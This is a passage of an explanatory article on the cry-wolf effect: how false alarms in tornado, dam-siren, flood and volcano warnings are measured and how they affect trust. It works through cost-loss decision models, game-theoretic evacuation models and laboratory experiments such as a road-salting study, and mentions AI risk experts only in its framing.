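# The cry-wolf effect: false alarms, trust in warnings, and AI risk experts

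## False alarms and how they are counted

The cry-wolf effect is a supposed fall in people's trust in warnings, or in their willingness to act on them, after earlier warnings of events that did not happen. The name comes from Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy who raises the alarm for fun until the villagers stop coming, and then meets a real wolf. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the effect in the laboratory in the 1980s. Since then, sociologists, economists and meteorologists have looked for it among people exposed to hurricanes, tornadoes and warning sirens. They disagree about its size and, for some hazards, about whether it exists. The same question arises for AI risk experts, the researchers and specialists who publicly warn of severe harm from AI systems. If that harm does not come when they said it might, do people stop listening to them, and should they?

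Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) report in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* that 74% of US tornado warnings over the previous five years were false alarms. The National Weather Service issues about 2,900 tornado warnings a year, according to *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes* from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). At that rate, roughly 2,100 of them are false. Many people who work on weather safety believe that so many false alarms will make the public complacent, and that people will fail to take shelter when a tornado does come.

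The Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down within the warning's area and period. The public uses the term more loosely. Nobody tells people afterwards which warnings were false, so they have to judge from what they saw and heard.

### Four outcomes, three measures

A warning followed by the event is a hit, a warning without the event is a false alarm, an event without a warning is a miss, and the absence of both is a correct silence. Suppose forecasters watch 10,000 storms, of which 100 produce a tornado. They issue tornado warnings for 70 of those 100 storms and for 210 of the other 9,900.

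| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 70 hits | 210 false alarms | 280 |
| No warning | 30 misses | 9,690 correct silences | 9,720 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Three measures come out of the table:

- Probability of detection = hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%.
- False positive rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences) = 210 ÷ 9,900, or about 2%.
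- False alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + hits) = 210 ÷ 280 = 75%.

The false positive rate and the false alarm ratio have the same numerator, the number of false alarms, and people often confuse them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless storms that the forecasters warned about, which was 2 in 100. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that were false, which was three in four. This ratio is closer to what people who hear the sirens experience.

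Many meteorologists call the false positive rate the "false alarm rate", which is easily confused with the false alarm ratio. Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues wrote "rate" for "ratio" in *False Alarms and Close Calls* (2007) and corrected this in *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009). They had checked 26 articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals and found that 10 used the terms inconsistently with the accepted definitions. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* wrongly defined the probability of detection as the percentage of warnings that accurately predict tornadoes. By that definition, the probability of detection and the false alarm ratio would always add up to 100%, but the article's figures for 2015 are 58% and 70%.

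How can forecasters who are right about 98% of harmless storms be wrong in 75% of their warnings? The answer lies in how rare tornadoes are. Write *d* for the probability of detection, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate, the share of storms that produce a tornado. Then

false alarms per hit = (*f* ÷ *d*) × (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*.

The first factor depends on the forecasters and the second only on the weather. With *b* at 1%, the second factor equals 99, so even a small *f* ÷ *d*, here about 0.03, yields three false alarms for every hit. The same forecasters would have a false alarm ratio of about 21% if 1,000 of the 10,000 storms produced a tornado, and 97% if only 10 did. To reduce the ratio to 25% in the original example without losing any hits, they would have to limit false alarms to about 23 in 9,900 harmless storms, a false positive rate of 0.24%. A high false alarm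 ratio for a rare event is therefore weak evidence, taken alone, that the person giving the warnings is bad at it.

The 2% false positive rate also depends on which quiet storms are counted as correct silences, and for tornadoes no natural list exists. In *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, Brooks and Correia (2018) assumed that tornadoes make up a tenth of the cases in which forecasters consider a warning, a value they call arbitrary. On that assumption, the same 70% detection and 75% false alarm ratio imply a false positive rate of about 23%. The false alarm ratio is more robust because it can be calculated without counting correct silences.

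### What fewer false alarms cost

Forecasters can always cut false alarms by demanding more evidence before they warn. Signal detection theory, a branch of mathematics for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, describes the tradeoff. It models a forecaster as combining radar images, spotters' reports and all other evidence about a storm into a single number, the weight of evidence for a tornado. Storms that produce tornadoes tend to score higher than storms that do not, but the two groups overlap. The forecaster warns when a storm scores above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better instruments, science or training can reduce the overlap. The distance between the two groups' average scores, in standard deviations, measures the forecaster's skill.

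The Weather Service has at times accepted more false alarms and at times tried to reduce them. When it missed its false alarm target for fiscal 2005, NOAA replied that emergency managers and the media had said in surveys that more false alarms were "tolerable" in exchange for longer lead times and better accuracy. After the tornadoes of spring 2011, including the one that struck Joplin, Missouri, reviews called for fewer false alarms, and the record of warnings looks different from 2012 on.

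Brooks and Correia reconstructed the change from 31 years of warnings. Until October 2007, the official count treated a tornado as detected even if the warning came after touchdown, so a service could have scored 100% without ever warning in advance. Brooks and Correia counted only warnings issued before the tornado. By that measure, forecasters gave advance warning of 26% of tornadoes in 1986, 70% in 2011 and 50% in 2016. Their average lead time stayed near 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011, then averaged 15.6 minutes over the next five years. Most of the drop in detections was for weak tornadoes, while lead time fell by about the same amount for weak and strong ones.

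According to the Christian Science Monitor, the false alarm ratio fell from 73% in 2011 to 70% in 2015, while detection on the official count fell from 75% to 58%. That is a larger drop in detection than Brooks and Correia's model predicts, which is about two points for each point off the false alarm ratio near the Weather Service's ratio at the time. The choice of years explains some of the difference, since 2011 was the best year for detection since 2003. The Weather Service also cut the default length of a warning from 45 to 30 minutes at about the same time, which further lowered detection and lead time.

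Brooks and Correia think forecasters' skill stayed roughly constant, because a loss of skill should have produced more misses and more false alarms, whereas misses rose as false alarms fell. For comparison, severe thunderstorm warnings, where nobody was pressing for fewer false alarms, showed little or no change in 2012. The evidence is still indirect, because it comes from the pattern of warnings rather than from records of forecasters' reasoning.

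In *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (2026), Alan Gerard, a former NOAA meteorologist, instead blames leaders who came to regard tornado warnings as a solved problem and let training dwindle. A slow decline in training would not easily explain a sudden break in 2012, but it could well explain why detection has stayed low since. Brooks and Correia's data stop at 2016, so they mostly do not cover that later period.

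*Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) lists three official goals: a false alarm ratio of at most 71%, a probability of detection of at least 72% and a lead time of at least 13 minutes. Over 12 years the Weather Service met the first goal nine times and consistently missed the other two. At a given level of skill, a stricter target for one makes the others harder to reach, which is why Brooks and Correia want officials to set them jointly.

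The right warning threshold depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. The verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, accepts deliberate over-forecasting of a rare event when a miss would have serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. For tornado warnings, Brooks and Correia knew of no work that had estimated the harm from each kind of error. Such an estimate should include the cry-wolf effect. Forecasters should tolerate a great many false alarms if each one only makes people spend an hour in the basement, but fewer if it also makes some of them stay upstairs during the next warning.

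### Unlucky forecasts, near misses and mistakes

The false alarm box in the table includes very different kinds of warnings. Some were justified even though the event didn't happen. For example, a forecaster may warn of a tornado because radar shows rotation and a quarter of similar storms produce one. If no tornado forms, the forecaster has still made no error and would be right to issue the same warning again on the same evidence.

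A near miss is an event that almost causes harm. If a tornado touches down a mile outside the warned area, the warning counts as a false alarm, just as it would if the sky had stayed clear. Barnes and colleagues argued in 2007 that because the official measures give no credit for such "close calls," the false alarm ratio misstates both the number of real false alarms and the ability of forecasters. They proposed a model of warning accuracy that includes close calls.

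An alert sent by mistake has no event behind it. Carnation, Washington, a town of just over 2,000 people, lies 14 river miles below the South Fork Tolt Dam, which the City of Seattle owns. For decades Seattle tested the town's evacuation sirens every Wednesday at noon. On Tuesday, July 28, 2020, a crew working on the equipment set off the sirens by mistake, and loudspeakers announced that the dam had failed. Roads clogged as people tried to leave. According to the City of Seattle's *Independent Review of the Tolt Early Warning System and Dam Safety* (2025), the false alarm ran for 38 minutes, and operators could not turn the system off even after they knew that the dam was sound.

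More soundings followed, which the reviewers traced to causes including computer problems, water in the equipment, a short circuit, human error and an unreadable display panel. High Country News reported that in March 2024 a contractor in another state programmed a test for noon Central time instead of Pacific. Sources disagree on the number of false alarms. The magazine Nautilus counted eight in four years and listed the August 2023 alarm as the sixth, while High Country News called it the second.

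The Carnation soundings came from problems with wiring and staff, not from the dam's condition. The reviewers cite an estimate that the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year. At those odds, a siren that went off by accident only once a century would still have a false alarm ratio of 99%. A false tornado warning still reflects a real storm, so it carries some information about the danger, whereas the Carnation soundings carried none.

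### Belief, trust and action

Studies of the cry-wolf effect often treat three outcomes as one: whether people believe the next warning, whether they trust the organisation behind it, and whether they do what it advises. Carnation shows how these can differ. Collienne Becker, who had tried to flee in 2020, expressed doubt about the warning when she told Nautilus that another siren would probably still make her panic, but that she would wait to find out whether it was real. She told High Country News that she distrusted Seattle Public Utilities, the dam's operator. Her doubts about the siren did not make her less afraid of a flood, and she still feared the dam after a tour meant to show her that it was safe.

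The effect on people's actions is harder to judge. The mayor, Jim Ribail, said he drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and nobody came. Another resident told the Seattle broadcaster KIRO 7 that people now sit at home and wait to see if the alarm is real. But the director of the senior center said the episode had left her organisation better prepared. These are only a few recollections, and people may have stayed away from the evacuation site because they had stopped caring or because they had checked their phones and learned that the alarm was false.

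Survey data can also show a relationship with one of the three outcomes but not another. Trainor and colleagues found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were, but it did predict whether they took protective action.

Warning fatigue is a fall in response caused by the number or duration of warnings, and it can set in even when every warning is accurate. Joseph Trujillo-Falcón, who studies weather communication at the University of Illinois, told NPR Illinois that each message makes people reassess the risk, and that after enough repetitions they may become desensitised (*Illinois' climate is changing. Should weather warnings change with it?*, 2026). He thinks people are tired because so many messages interrupt them without telling them what to do. People who switch off all emergency alerts on their phones because they get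 too many missing-person notices may also stop receiving tornado warnings.

Both causes contributed in Carnation. Weekly tests are accurate, since they are announced as tests over the loudspeaker, but they add up to hundreds of siren soundings a decade. The federal regulator blamed both the frequent testing and the false alarms, writing that they had "clearly become detrimental instead of beneficial to public safety". Seattle has since cut the audible tests to one a year, according to the City of Seattle's *Tolt Dam Early Warning System* page.

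After the Joplin tornado, the Weather Service treated frequent sirens and false alarms as one cause. Its survey found residents desensitised by "the perceived frequency of siren activation (false alarms)", as quoted in the Christian Science Monitor, and Brooks told the newspaper that the survey was a key reason for the new attention to false alarms. But a siren may sound often because forecasters are often wrong or because the town has a lot of dangerous weather. Raising the threshold reduces both total warnings and false ones, so even if residents had responded better after 2012, that alone could not have shown whether the frequency of warnings or their inaccuracy had been putting them off.

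## How much a false alarm should lower trust, in theory

Whether people overreact to false alarms depends on how much a reasonable person would react. The usual starting point is the cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have applied to weather warnings since the 1920s. Let *C* be the cost of a precaution, *L* the loss it would prevent and *p* the probability of the event. Taking the precaution costs *C* for certain, while going without it costs *pL* on average, so the precaution is worthwhile when

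*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

The right-hand side is the cost-loss ratio. At a ratio of 1 to 100, a person should act on any warning that has more than a 1% chance of being right. Warnings are then worth answering even with up to 99 false alarms per real event, because 100 precautions cost no more than the one loss they prevent.

People with different cost-to-loss ratios should respond differently to the same forecast. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) turns this rule into a laboratory game in which players either pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. A player who knows only that the loss occurs half the time should pay if the cost is 25 tokens and take the risk if it is 75.

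The rule minimises average cost, so someone who could not recover from the loss should act at a lower probability. The probability *p* is the chance of harm to the listener, which can be much lower than the share of warnings that come true. A tornado follows about 26% of US tornado warnings, but it strikes only a small part of the warned area. If it struck one home in a hundred there, a household's risk per warning would be 0.26%, and sheltering would be worthwhile only if the loss were nearly 400 times the cost. Death or serious injury could easily be that much worse than an hour in the basement.

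### What ten false alarms should do to an estimate

Listeners rarely know *p*, so they have to estimate it from experience. Imagine a listener who starts out believing that 50% of warnings are right. She holds this belief with the weight of ten past warnings, as if she had already heard five hits and five false alarms. After ten more false alarms, her tally is five hits in 20 warnings, and her estimate is 25%. (This is Bayes' rule with a beta distribution as the prior.)

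| New false alarms in a row | Estimated chance that the next warning is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 45% |
| 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 25% |
| 40 | 10% |
| 490 | 1% |

After ten false alarms, the listener's trust has halved from 0.5 to 0.25, but her behaviour may not have changed. She should still act on the next warning if her cost-loss ratio is below 0.25, and she should have been ignoring warnings from the start if it is above 0.5. Only listeners with ratios between 0.25 and 0.5 should change what they do.

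People should therefore keep taking cheap precautions after more false alarms than it takes to make them give up expensive ones. Suppose a shopkeeper hears flood warnings, and moving her car uphill has a ratio of 0.01 while closing the shop for the day has a ratio of 0.4. She should stop closing the shop after three false alarms but keep moving the car until there have been 490. Even in the same town, researchers should find little or no cry-wolf effect if they ask about cheap precautions, and more if they ask about costly ones.

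The fall in trust also depends on what the listener believed before. If she had held her 50% estimate as firmly as if it came from 100 past warnings, ten false alarms would only have lowered it to 45%. Someone who already knows that 75% of warnings are false would learn even less from three false alarms in a row, because any three warnings would all be false 42% of the time.

A reasonable listener would consider why false alarms happened as well as how many there were. If a false alarm came from a broken sensor that engineers have since replaced, it gives little reason to doubt the next warning. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing note from University College London, writes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as readily as before, but that repeated false alarms can make warnings less effective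 over time. An explanation should help less if the cause is likely to recur, as the people of Carnation found with their sirens.

### When the warner and the listener have different ratios

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) assign dollar values to Aesop's fable. Six villagers who run to the pasture each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each. Responding therefore costs $60 and a wolf attack costs $600, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. An honest shepherd boy should raise the alarm whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even though as many as 90% of his alarms could then be false. The villagers stopped responding at a false-alarm rate of about 67%, which was too early at these prices.

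But this calculation treats the village as one person. Running costs a villager who owns no sheep $10 and saves nothing of his own, so he has no selfish reason to run, however likely a wolf is. He can be right to ignore an alarm that the boy was right to raise.

The mismatch does more damage when listeners hear a siren but not the probability behind it. For example, an agency with a ratio of 0.1 might issue 100 warnings, 80 at a probability of 15% and 20 at 80%. On average, 28 come true. The shopkeeper, whose ratio for closing is 0.4, knows only that 28% of warnings are right, so she correctly ignores them all, including the 20 strong ones she would have acted on had she known their probability. If one flood costs her one unit, ignoring every warning costs her 28 units on average, closing for every warning costs 40, and closing only for the strong ones would cost 20.

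Stating the probability would let the person receiving the warning choose the cheapest option. Roulston and Smith therefore want forecasters to issue only probabilities, unless they are willing to state and defend their assumptions about the public's costs and patience. Stated probabilities also let people score a forecaster later.

A listener who knows that the warner has a lower ratio may also suspect the warner of exaggerating. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, model this as a game between an authority and an evacuee:

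1. A threat either exists or does not, and both players know how likely it is beforehand.
2. The authority receives a threatening or a reassuring signal from a detector. Both players know how accurate the detector is.
3. The authority orders an evacuation or stays silent.
4. The evacuee sees the order but not the signal. She estimates the probability of a threat and decides whether to leave. Without an order, she stays.

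The evacuee and the authority each follow a version of the cost-loss rule. In an invented example, the threat has a prior probability of 10%, the detector is 80% accurate and leaving is always safe. A threatening signal raises the probability of a threat to 31%, and a reassuring one lowers it to 2.7%. The evacuee is willing to leave if the probability is above 20%. The authority wants her to leave if it is above 1.5%, because the authority counts the burden of the evacuation as only 1% of the harm at stake and the burden of giving the order as another 0.5%.

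If the authority gave orders only after threatening signals, the evacuee would always obey. But the authority would then be tempted to order her out after reassuring signals too, since the 2.7% chance of a real threat is still above its own threshold. If it gave an order after every signal, orders would carry no information and she would stay, because the 10% chance of a threat is below her threshold. In equilibrium, the authority orders an evacuation after every threatening signal and 22% of reassuring ones, and the evacuee obeys 29% of orders, so she leaves in only about 25% of real threats.

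With a better detector, one that is 90% accurate, a reassuring signal lowers the probability of a threat to 1.2%, which is below the authority's threshold for ordering an evacuation. The authority then gives orders only after threatening signals, and the evacuee always obeys and escapes nine threats in ten. This is why Rigos and colleagues recommend investing in detection. Making orders more expensive to issue would also make them more credible, but it would be wasteful.

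The cry-wolf outcome can occur only if the evacuee would stay based on the prior probability of a threat alone. The paper's numerical example does not meet this condition. Its evacuee initially believes the chance of a threat is 5 in 10,000, and she should leave whenever the chance is above about 1.3 in 10,000, so by the model's equations she would obey every order.

Rigos and colleagues infer that authorities should announce drills, although the model does not include them. In the example with the better detector, the authority gives 18 orders in every 100 periods, and nine of them are for real threats. If it added 30 unannounced drills, only nine of the 48 orders, or 19%, would be for real threats, and the evacuee should stop leaving. If it announced the drills, any other order would still mean a 50% chance of a threat. But the model leaves out warning fatigue, which even announced drills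 can increase, as Carnation's siren tests did.

The game also leaves out the evacuee's memory of past alarms. She distrusts the order because she knows the authority's incentives, and would do so even if she had never experienced a false alarm. The game therefore explains suspicion of a warner's motives better than it explains a loss of trust after false alarms.

### Setting the threshold when trust can fall

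How should forecasters choose a threshold if false alarms make people less likely to comply? In the simplest version of Roulston and Smith's model, forecast probabilities range evenly from 0 to 100%, and the share of people who comply equals the warning threshold. If forecasters warn at anything above 30%, for instance, 30% of people comply. Writing *c* for the cost-loss ratio, the threshold with the lowest average cost is

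*p*\* = [2*c* + √(4*c*² − 6*c* + 3)] ÷ 3.

When precautions cost almost nothing, this comes to about 58%. If everyone always complied, it would be close to zero. The following figures, calculated from the model for free precautions, show why a middle value does best:

| Warning threshold | Share of losses that a warning precedes | Share of people who comply | Share of losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
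| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

The UK's Met Office used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, and Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance might justify it. Their more detailed model supports this only weakly. When high probabilities are rare, as they are for severe weather, a threshold of 60% is best only if the public is very intolerant of false alarms. Even then, raising it to 60% reduces average costs by less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certain forecasts, which forecasters can seldom make. The largest saving, over 50%, comes when confident forecasts are common, the cost-loss ratio is 0.01 and people are only slightly intolerant of false alarms. The best threshold in that case is about 30%.

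All these results assume a cry-wolf effect, so they aren't evidence that one exists. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that the relationship between false alarms and compliance was poorly understood.

*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) simulates floods in a town whose trust in warnings changes over time. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.1 after a correct warning, falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a flood without a warning, and stays the same when there is neither a warning nor a flood. The town's preparedness is half trust and half memory of past floods, which grows after a damaging flood and then fades with a half-life of 25 years. A damaging flood without a warning therefore refreshes memory but reduces trust. When forecasters warn of a flood, full preparedness prevents 80% of the damage and a preparedness of one half prevents about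 55%.

In one simulated history, a run of false alarms between years 430 and 440 lowered trust. Forecasters correctly warned of a severe flood in year 452, but it still did more damage than in a version of the model where only memory counted. Over 1,000 simulated years, the best threshold for issuing a warning was fairly high even when precautions were free, because each false alarm increased the damage from future floods, an effect Sawada and colleagues call an "implicit cost". Trust mattered most in towns with high levees, where floods are so rare that memory fades and forecasters get few chances to win trust back.

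The best threshold for issuing a warning is also higher if false alarms damage trust more than misses do, and lower if the reverse is true. This matters more when forecasts are better.

The rule for trust is the weakest part of the model. Because a hit raises trust by as much as a false alarm lowers it, trust falls in the long run whenever more than half of warnings are false. Trust in a service with the false alarm ratio of US tornado warnings would fall from full to zero in about 20 warnings, even without any misses. To keep trust steady, a hit would have to raise it nearly three times as much as a false alarm lowers it. In the updating example, by contrast, each further false alarm surprises the listener less, and her estimate never reaches zero. Sawada and colleagues say that data do not fully support their treatment of trust, and they gave trust and memory equal weight because nobody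 knew the right proportions.

Their simulations may still help explain why field studies disagree. Near the best threshold, small changes make little difference to total losses. If a country's warning criteria are already close to the best, comparing regions with somewhat different false alarm ratios would reveal only a weak cry-wolf effect, or none. Instead of comparing regions, Sawada and colleagues recommend tracking how people's behaviour changes after recent hits and false alarms.

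When missing a real threat can kill many people, a large number of false alarms may be worth their cost. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026), Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues tested this at five volcanoes with a machine-learning model that uses seismic data to estimate how likely an eruption is within 48 hours. For each possible alarm threshold, they added the cost of false alarms to the losses from missed eruptions, then compared the total with the losses if nobody had ever acted.

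Mount Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, is the most lopsided case. A false alarm that closes the trails and ropeways costs an assumed $1 million a day, and a missed eruption costs $400 million. The model would have caught the eruption and raised 40 false alarms costing $40 million, reducing losses by 90%. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where an eruption killed 22 people in 2019, the reduction would have been 36%.

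These savings partly reflect hindsight, because an agency cannot know the best threshold in advance. The Ontake result also rests on one eruption. At Whakaari the best threshold was about 0.85 to 0.9, but the score it applies to is not a calibrated probability, so the threshold cannot be compared with Roulston and Smith's 58%.

The calculation also assumes that every alarm leads to action and that evacuation removes all danger to life. At Ontake, the forecasts could have fallen well short of this and still broken even, because avoiding only 10% of the $400 million loss would have covered the $40 million spent on false alarms. Getting officials and businesses to accept the 40 closures may be harder. At Whakaari, tour operators bear much of the cost of a closure, while visitors and guides face most of the danger, so the two groups again have different ratios of cost to loss.

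Ardid and colleagues suggest adding a trust variable like the one in the flood model. They also show that keeping an alarm active until the score has stayed low for five days avoids a stream of brief alarms without raising the threshold. At Whakaari, this would have put warnings in force on 118 of 1,645 days, including the period before the fatal eruption.

### Whose count of false alarms

The models that link trust or compliance to past accuracy assume that people count false alarms as officials do, but modelling can't establish whether they do. Suppose the ten false alarms in the updating example were tornado warnings, and four of them came with storms that brought down trees in the listener's street. The Weather Service would still record ten false alarms, but she may count those four warnings as right. She would then have nine hits in 20 warnings, and her estimate would be 45% instead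 of 25%. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.3, she should act on the next warning by her own count and ignore it by the official one. She could also count a correct warning as false because the tornado struck the far side of the county.

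## Laboratory experiments on repeated false alarms

In laboratory experiments, researchers choose how many warnings will be false and usually tell participants the outcome of each one, so both know how many false alarms there have been. Breznitz, whose work later researchers built on, threatened people with painful electric shocks and then cancelled the shocks. According to Nautilus, he found that every false alarm made the warning system seem less trustworthy.

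His book, *Cry Wolf* (1984), moves from this simple threat to situations in which people could protect themselves, sometimes under time pressure. Breznitz studied their fear, their protective behaviour and their performance on other tasks. He described the effects as relatively strong and reliable, but he deliberately used intense threats because he thought personality differences matter less under strong stress. Milder warnings may therefore produce weaker or more varied reactions.

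Fear is also an indirect measure of belief. In *Termination of a stressful task reduces fear of an approaching shock*, Hess and Breznitz had 96 people wait six minutes for an unavoidable shock. Half of them also did a stressful task that ended 30 seconds before the shock was due. When the task ended, they relaxed and their heart rates indicated less fear of the shock, although nothing had made it less likely. A calmer response to a repeated threat could likewise come from relief or habit rather than disbelief. Calmness is better evidence that a warning has lost credibility if people also do less to protect themselves.

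Breznitz also tried to restore credibility by explaining what had caused the false alarms. Later research on drivers suggests that causes matter. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, cite several studies in which drivers were more willing to keep complying if they could see a plausible reason for an alarm. For example, a driver might forgive a warning about a pedestrian who stopped at the kerb, but not one on an empty road. Similarly, a tornado warning for a rotating storm has a plausible reason even if no tornado forms, unlike Carnation's accidental sirens.

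### Slower answers and matched answers

People can respond to an alarm late as well as not at all. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people responded more slowly when a smaller share of alarms was correct (a lower predictive value). In a psychology dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) lists similar results for maritime students who used an automated system to identify disturbances. A delay of a few seconds makes little difference to a hurricane evacuation but can make a collision warning useless.

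Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) described probability matching, in which people answer alarms about as often as the alarms are true, so if 40% are real, they answer about 40%. LeClerc also credits the three researchers with finding an all-or-nothing approach, in which people answer every alarm or none.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if people can't tell which alarms are real. Let *r* be the share of alarms a person answers and *p* the share that are real. With *C* and *L* as in the cost-loss rule, the average cost per alarm is

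*rC* + (1 − *r*)*pL*.

The expected cost is a straight line in *r*, so it is always lowest when someone answers every alarm or none, as the cost-loss rule advises. Suppose answering costs $1,000, the loss is $5,000 and 40% of alarms are real. Answering every alarm costs $1,000 per alarm, and answering none costs an average of $2,000. Someone who answers 40% of alarms to match the share that are real pays an average of $1,600, because she skips the other 60% without knowing which are false.

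Matching can look like a reasonable loss of trust. If the share of real alarms fell from 60% to 40%, a person who matches would respond a third less often, even though the payoffs would still favor answering every alarm. Responding to only some alarms makes more sense when people have other evidence, such as a view of the road or the sky, that helps them pick out the real ones.

### The road-salting experiment

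LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the effect with weather advice, and LeClerc's dissertation gives the results in detail. They got the idea from an earlier experiment, in which participants got advice from a computer program on when to salt a town's roads against ice. Almost 60% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. On average, participants followed the advice for only three nights before abandoning it, even though following it would have benefited them in the long run. Explaining how the program worked made no difference.

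In the new experiment, psychology students played managers of a road maintenance company. The researchers excluded data from 34 students, leaving 354. On each of 60 simulated nights, the students saw a temperature forecast, decided whether to salt the roads, and then learned the actual temperature. Salting cost $1,000, and a freeze on unsalted roads cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. It froze on 18 of the nights.

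Most students received the program's advice along with the temperature forecast. To vary the number of false alarms, LeClerc and Joslyn set the program to recommend salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing. Half of the advised groups also saw the chance of freezing as a number. A control group saw only the temperature forecast.

| Threshold for advising salt | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Misses | Trust (1 to 6) | Compliance score | Average cost per night |
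|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 | $1,056 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 | $1,019 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 | $1,012 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 | $1,020 |

The last three columns average the results across students who saw the probability and those who did not. A compliance score of 1 means students made the recommended choice no more often than the control group, who never saw the advice. The cost is what each student's choices would cost on average given the chance of freezing, which removes luck from the comparison.

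Compliance was significantly lower at the 10% threshold than at 20%, by about half a standard deviation (calculated from LeClerc's figures). Students at the 10% threshold, who had more false alarms, also made costlier decisions. But fewer false alarms did not always help. At the 40% threshold, students gave the advice their highest trust rating but followed it no more than chance agreement would produce. The program failed to warn of 11 of the 18 freezes at that threshold, which LeClerc thinks may have discouraged students from following its advice. High trust can therefore accompany low compliance, even in the same people.

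### How one paper became evidence for both sides

PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) quotes LeClerc and Joslyn calling their result the first controlled evidence they knew of for a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions. PreventionWeb, a disaster-risk website, also presented the result as the first evidence of the effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, cite LeClerc and Joslyn's paper as evidence for the effect. But Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2021), in *Socio-meteorology*, an earlier version of their flood model, list the same paper among studies suggesting that the effect is a myth.

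They cite different comparisons. Raising the program's threshold from 10% to 20% removed nine false alarms and significantly improved compliance. Raising it again, from 20% to 30%, removed 11 more, but made no significant difference to trust, compliance or decisions among students who saw only the advice. Sawada and colleagues relied on this second comparison, in which LeClerc and Joslyn found no sign that forecasters who already use the best threshold would gain compliance by raising it.

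Neither comparison isolates the effect of false alarms. The false alarm ratio differed by only about four points in each, so it cannot easily explain on its own why compliance improved in one case and not the other. At the 10% threshold, the program recommended salting on 11 extra nights when the chance of freezing was below 20%, too low for salting to be worth its cost. Students who could see the probability were right to ignore that advice, and the others may have sensed that it was too cautious. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% added four misses, which could have offset any benefit from having fewer false alarms.

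The experiment also tested only a narrow range of false alarm ratios. Even in the group with the fewest false alarms, more than half the alarms were false. The experiment is good evidence that people follow advice less when it is very overcautious, but we can infer little from it about how they would respond if the false alarm ratio fell from 70% to 20%.

### Adding a probability

Telling students the chance of freezing helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students whose program used the 20% threshold, those who saw the probability had a compliance score of 1.20, against 1.11 for those who saw only the advice. Their average cost per night was $991, against $1,050. Their trust was also higher, 2.83 against 2.42, but that difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

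Decisions by students in the control group cost the company $1,084 a night, compared with $920 for perfect decisions. Advice alone closed about a fifth of that gap, while advice with a probability closed more than half. LeClerc and Joslyn therefore recommend adding probabilities to warnings rather than withholding warnings to avoid false alarms.

Bolton and Katok similarly found, using a cost-loss game, that a probability was better than a flat recommendation at persuading players to depart from their usual choice. A flat recommendation implies certainty, so a false alarm discredits it more than it does a probability. Giving players both kept most of the advantages of each, but explaining how the risk figures had led to the recommendation was a poor substitute for giving the figures.

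A low probability can also discourage people from taking a worthwhile precaution. In LeClerc's earlier salting experiments, salting cost 17% as much as the loss from an untreated freeze, so students should have salted on nights when the chance of freezing was about 17% to 23%. Those who saw the probability salted less often on such nights than those who saw only a temperature. LeClerc suspected that precautions seem pointless when the event happens only one time in five. This is a problem for warnings of unlikely disasters, because a 1% chance may justify action but seem too low to act on.

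### Paying for protection

A yes-or-no choice can hide a small loss of trust. Someone who doubts a flood warning may still move her car but buy fewer sandbags. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues measured such partial reactions in an online experiment by asking 2,000 UK residents how much they would pay for protection.

Participants played ten seasons, starting each with 500 points. They saw a forecast with the probability of an extreme season, plus a warning if that probability was 60% or higher, and named the most they would pay for full protection. They then learned whether the season had been extreme. At the end, the computer picked one season to count and drew a random price. Participants who had offered at least that price bought protection at that price. The others kept all their points if the season had been normal and lost them all if it had been extreme. Because the offer did not affect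 the price, participants gained nothing by naming more or less than the most they would really pay.

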